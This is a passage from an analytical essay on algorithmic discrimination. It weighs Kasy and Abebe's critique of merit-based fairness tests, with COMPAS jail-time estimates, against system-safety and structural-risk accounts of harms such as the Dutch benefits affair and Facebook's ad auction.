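By this definition, a system can be unfair in only three ways. The decision-maker may not really be pursuing its stated objective, perhaps because it dislikes a group. It may measure merit wrongly, or its predictions may be imperfect. The faults in the table are mostly of the last two kinds. The health-care algorithm measured need by cost, and the face-analysis programs predicted badly for some people. Under this definition, the objective itself cannot be unfair. If iTutorGroup's students had refused to book anyone over 55, tutors over that age would have had no "merit" in this sense, and rejecting them all would have counted as fair.

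One of Kasy and Abebe's two further objections is that fairness tests look only at how the system treats people and ignore what those people already have. For example, an employer might choose from 400 people, half from a group that starts with one unit of income each and half from a group that starts with none. A job adds one unit, and half of each group would do it well. With a subsidy for hiring from the poorer group, the employer hires all 200 of its members and the 100 good workers from the richer group, so everybody ends up with at least one unit. Without the subsidy, it hires only the good workers from each group, so the system passes the fairness test but leaves 100 people in the poorer group with nothing.

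The tests also compare groups and don't measure inequality within them. An employer can sometimes equalise the average merit of its hires across the two groups by rejecting the weakest acceptable candidates from one group, without hiring anyone extra from the other.

They also tested the argument on the Broward County data. They compared the actual COMPAS scores with two invented sets, one that lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point, and one that predicted new arrests perfectly. They then estimated how long each person would have spent in jail.

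| Scores | Flagged people who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Racial gap in days | Spread of the middle half, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between and within racial groups rises from each scenario to the next as predictive parity improves. Their figures show this within groups, but the gap between groups nearly doubles at the first step and then barely changes. Perfect prediction would therefore have met the test of fairness completely while leaving the racial gap in jail time almost unchanged, which is enough for their argument. The estimates also assume that, among people with the same recorded history, the score is unrelated to anything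 else that affects time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe themselves call a strong assumption.

The formal argument has a good answer. It shows that a fair system is only as just as its objective, but anyone who worries about specification failure already thinks the objective matters. Where merit means need, as it should in a care programme, treating people of equal merit equally is close to what justice requires. Kasy and Abebe also limit their argument to standards based on merit. Disparate impact, as they use the term, doesn't refer to merit, so it can still reflect the inequality.

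### Measuring power

Someone still has to choose the objective, and Kasy and Abebe offer a way to study whose interests that choice serves. They work backwards from decisions. Suppose society gives a weight $\omega$ to each unit of benefit that a person receives. A person should then get a place in a programme if

$$\omega \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost}$$

If we know the benefit, the cost and the decision, we can work out which weights would make the decision correct.

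In the invented health system that spends less on group B, two patients each have a need of 9, but the software admits the one from group A and refuses the one from group B. Suppose a place costs $900 and would bring either patient 9 units of benefit. The decision is right only if a unit of benefit is worth more than $100 for the patient from group A and less than $100 for the patient from group B. This calculation expresses in dollars Benjamin's remark that health systems value Black patients less.

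The weights describe only the decisions, so a careless developer and a bigoted one who produced the same ranking would get the same weights. Kasy and Abebe's method can therefore show that a system treats some people as if they mattered less, but it can't show whether anybody chose this political effect or an accident caused it.

### Accidents that involve an organisation

Some researchers keep the word "accident" but change what an investigation of one must cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems from the 2016 paper with real failures. For harm during exploration, it uses fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars. The Uber car failed to identify a woman crossing the road while the test driver was looking at her phone. But managers could have checked on drivers and rarely did, and the official investigation blamed the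 company's "inadequate safety culture".

Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is closer to discrimination. Netflix released viewers' records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over the loss of privacy. The release helped the company but directly harmed other people. Raji and Dobbe argue that powerful organisations sometimes make such trades knowingly, and that the 2016 framework leaves this out because it assumes "benevolent designer intent". Their third example is IBM's Watson, which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million trying to use. It learned from guidelines and published studies instead of patients' records, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients.

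None of these failures is a case of discrimination, so they can't show how well the 2016 categories fit it. The criticism still applies to discrimination, though it fits Facebook after 2019 and the Dutch cabinets better than it fits the developers of the health-care algorithm, who had little to gain from a label that missed avoidable hospital stays.

In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, whether a system malfunctioned or a person abused it. They added a third category, structural risks, which arise from the incentives and pressures around a technology. The price gap in job advertisements fits this category, since thousands of advertisers produced it without any of them making a mistake or meaning harm. The category's weakness is that almost everything has a structural cause, so a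 structural explanation is useful only if it identifies somebody who could change the structure, as Facebook could have changed its auction.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that grew up around aircraft and other dangerous machinery. It applies the lessons of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents involve the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine. A perfectly reliable component can still take part in an accident. Leveson also found that nearly all serious accidents involving software over about twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This is good evidence for the view that failures come from specification, although her "requirements" cover much more than an objective function.

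Dobbe checks whether whoever controls a process has a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, information about what is happening, and an adequate understanding of how the process works. He finds all four badly lacking in the Dutch benefits affair, where officials could take a family's money without any understanding of what that did to the family. He partly confuses the benefits model with SyRI, a separate fraud-detection system that a Dutch court ruled unlawful in 2020. His diagnosis still fits the benefits affair, except that ministers and managers did get information, in letters from ruined parents and a senior lawyer's memo.

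Inaction after a warning is common in disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that events such as Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak were not freak accidents, because people knew of the dangers beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. If accidents can have political causes, the Dutch affair could count as one, but the word "accident" would then no longer imply that nobody was to blame.

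Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, compared two methods that safety engineers use. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list what each part should do and how it might fail. They might find nothing wrong with Facebook's auction this way, because every part worked. In system theoretic process analysis, they first identify who has a stake in the system and what those people could lose, then look for any action, or failure to act, that could lead to the loss. An analyst who had listed "women do not hear about the job" as a loss would have had a reason to examine the auction. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage ethical risks at six companies, and concluded that such methods would give the work useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry.

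But somebody has to write the list of losses. For a system like COMPAS, the list would include both an innocent person in jail and a crime by someone the court released, and the method doesn't determine how many of one to accept to prevent the other. Dobbe acknowledges that system safety methods will always "impose power relationships", and he asks their users to be open about it.

Leveson's last lesson is that blame is the enemy of safety, because people hide their mistakes when they fear punishment. Avoiding blame has worked well in aviation, where everyone wants a safe landing and the pilot shares the passengers' risk. It suits discrimination less well. The Dutch ministers did not share the harm done to parents who lost their homes, and to those parents an inquiry that avoided blame would have sounded much like Rutte's "terrible accident". Dobbe replies that system safety has helped to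 assign individual responsibility more effectively. That may be true in an airline, but the tax authority misinformed the data protection authority about its use of nationality, and an organisation that does that needs an outside investigator with the power to punish.

### Whether the two exclude each other

Calling a harm a specification failure conflicts with calling it political only when both descriptions refer to the same harm, by the same party, at the same time. Most of the cases contain more than one harm. In the Dutch affair, for example, the crude proxy for lawful residence was a specification failure, while the all-or-nothing repayment rule was policy.

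It helps to ask what would have happened if the system had done exactly what its owner wanted. Call the harm the system actually did $H$, and the harm it would have done in that imaginary case $H^*$. Then

$$H = (H - H^*) + H^*$$

The bracketed term is the harm from the system's failure to do what the owner wanted, and $H^*$ is the harm from what the owner wanted. For iTutorGroup, the bracketed term is zero. For an employer who tells a language model to treat identical CVs identically, $H^*$ is zero as far as that instruction goes, and the whole disparity falls in the bracketed term. The health-care algorithm's harm belongs mostly in the bracketed term if the buyer was a hospital looking for sick patients, and mostly in $H^*$ if the buyer was an insurer forecasting its bills.

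For COMPAS, the split depends on which harm we count. If the court wanted perfect predictions of new arrests, a score that met that goal would have flagged no defendant who stayed free of arrest. ProPublica's false positives would then all fall in the bracket, though no designer could have avoided them entirely. If the harm is the racial gap in jail time, half a day falls in the bracket and 23 days in $H^*$, by Kasy and Abebe's estimate. A reporter who counts false positives could therefore correctly attribute them to prediction error, while an economist who counts days in jail could correctly attribute most of the gap to a political choice.

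The sum is only as reliable as the evidence of what the owner wanted, which the owner usually holds. A company can make $H^*$ look smaller by describing its aims generously after the event. The political critics are right to distrust such descriptions, and what the company did once it knew about the discrimination is better evidence of its aims.

The two kinds of harm also produce each other. Narayanan describes how officials leave the choice of objective to the people building a model, who may choose whatever is technically convenient. Bills are easier to obtain than measurements of health, and the patients who would have objected to the label had no say in choosing it. Their lack of power makes an ordinary mistake more likely and delays its discovery. The mistake becomes political if the owner finds out and decides that it is not worth fixing. Just as many women may miss the advertisement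 as before, but some of the harm has moved from the bracket into $H^*$, because tolerating it is now part of what the owner wants.
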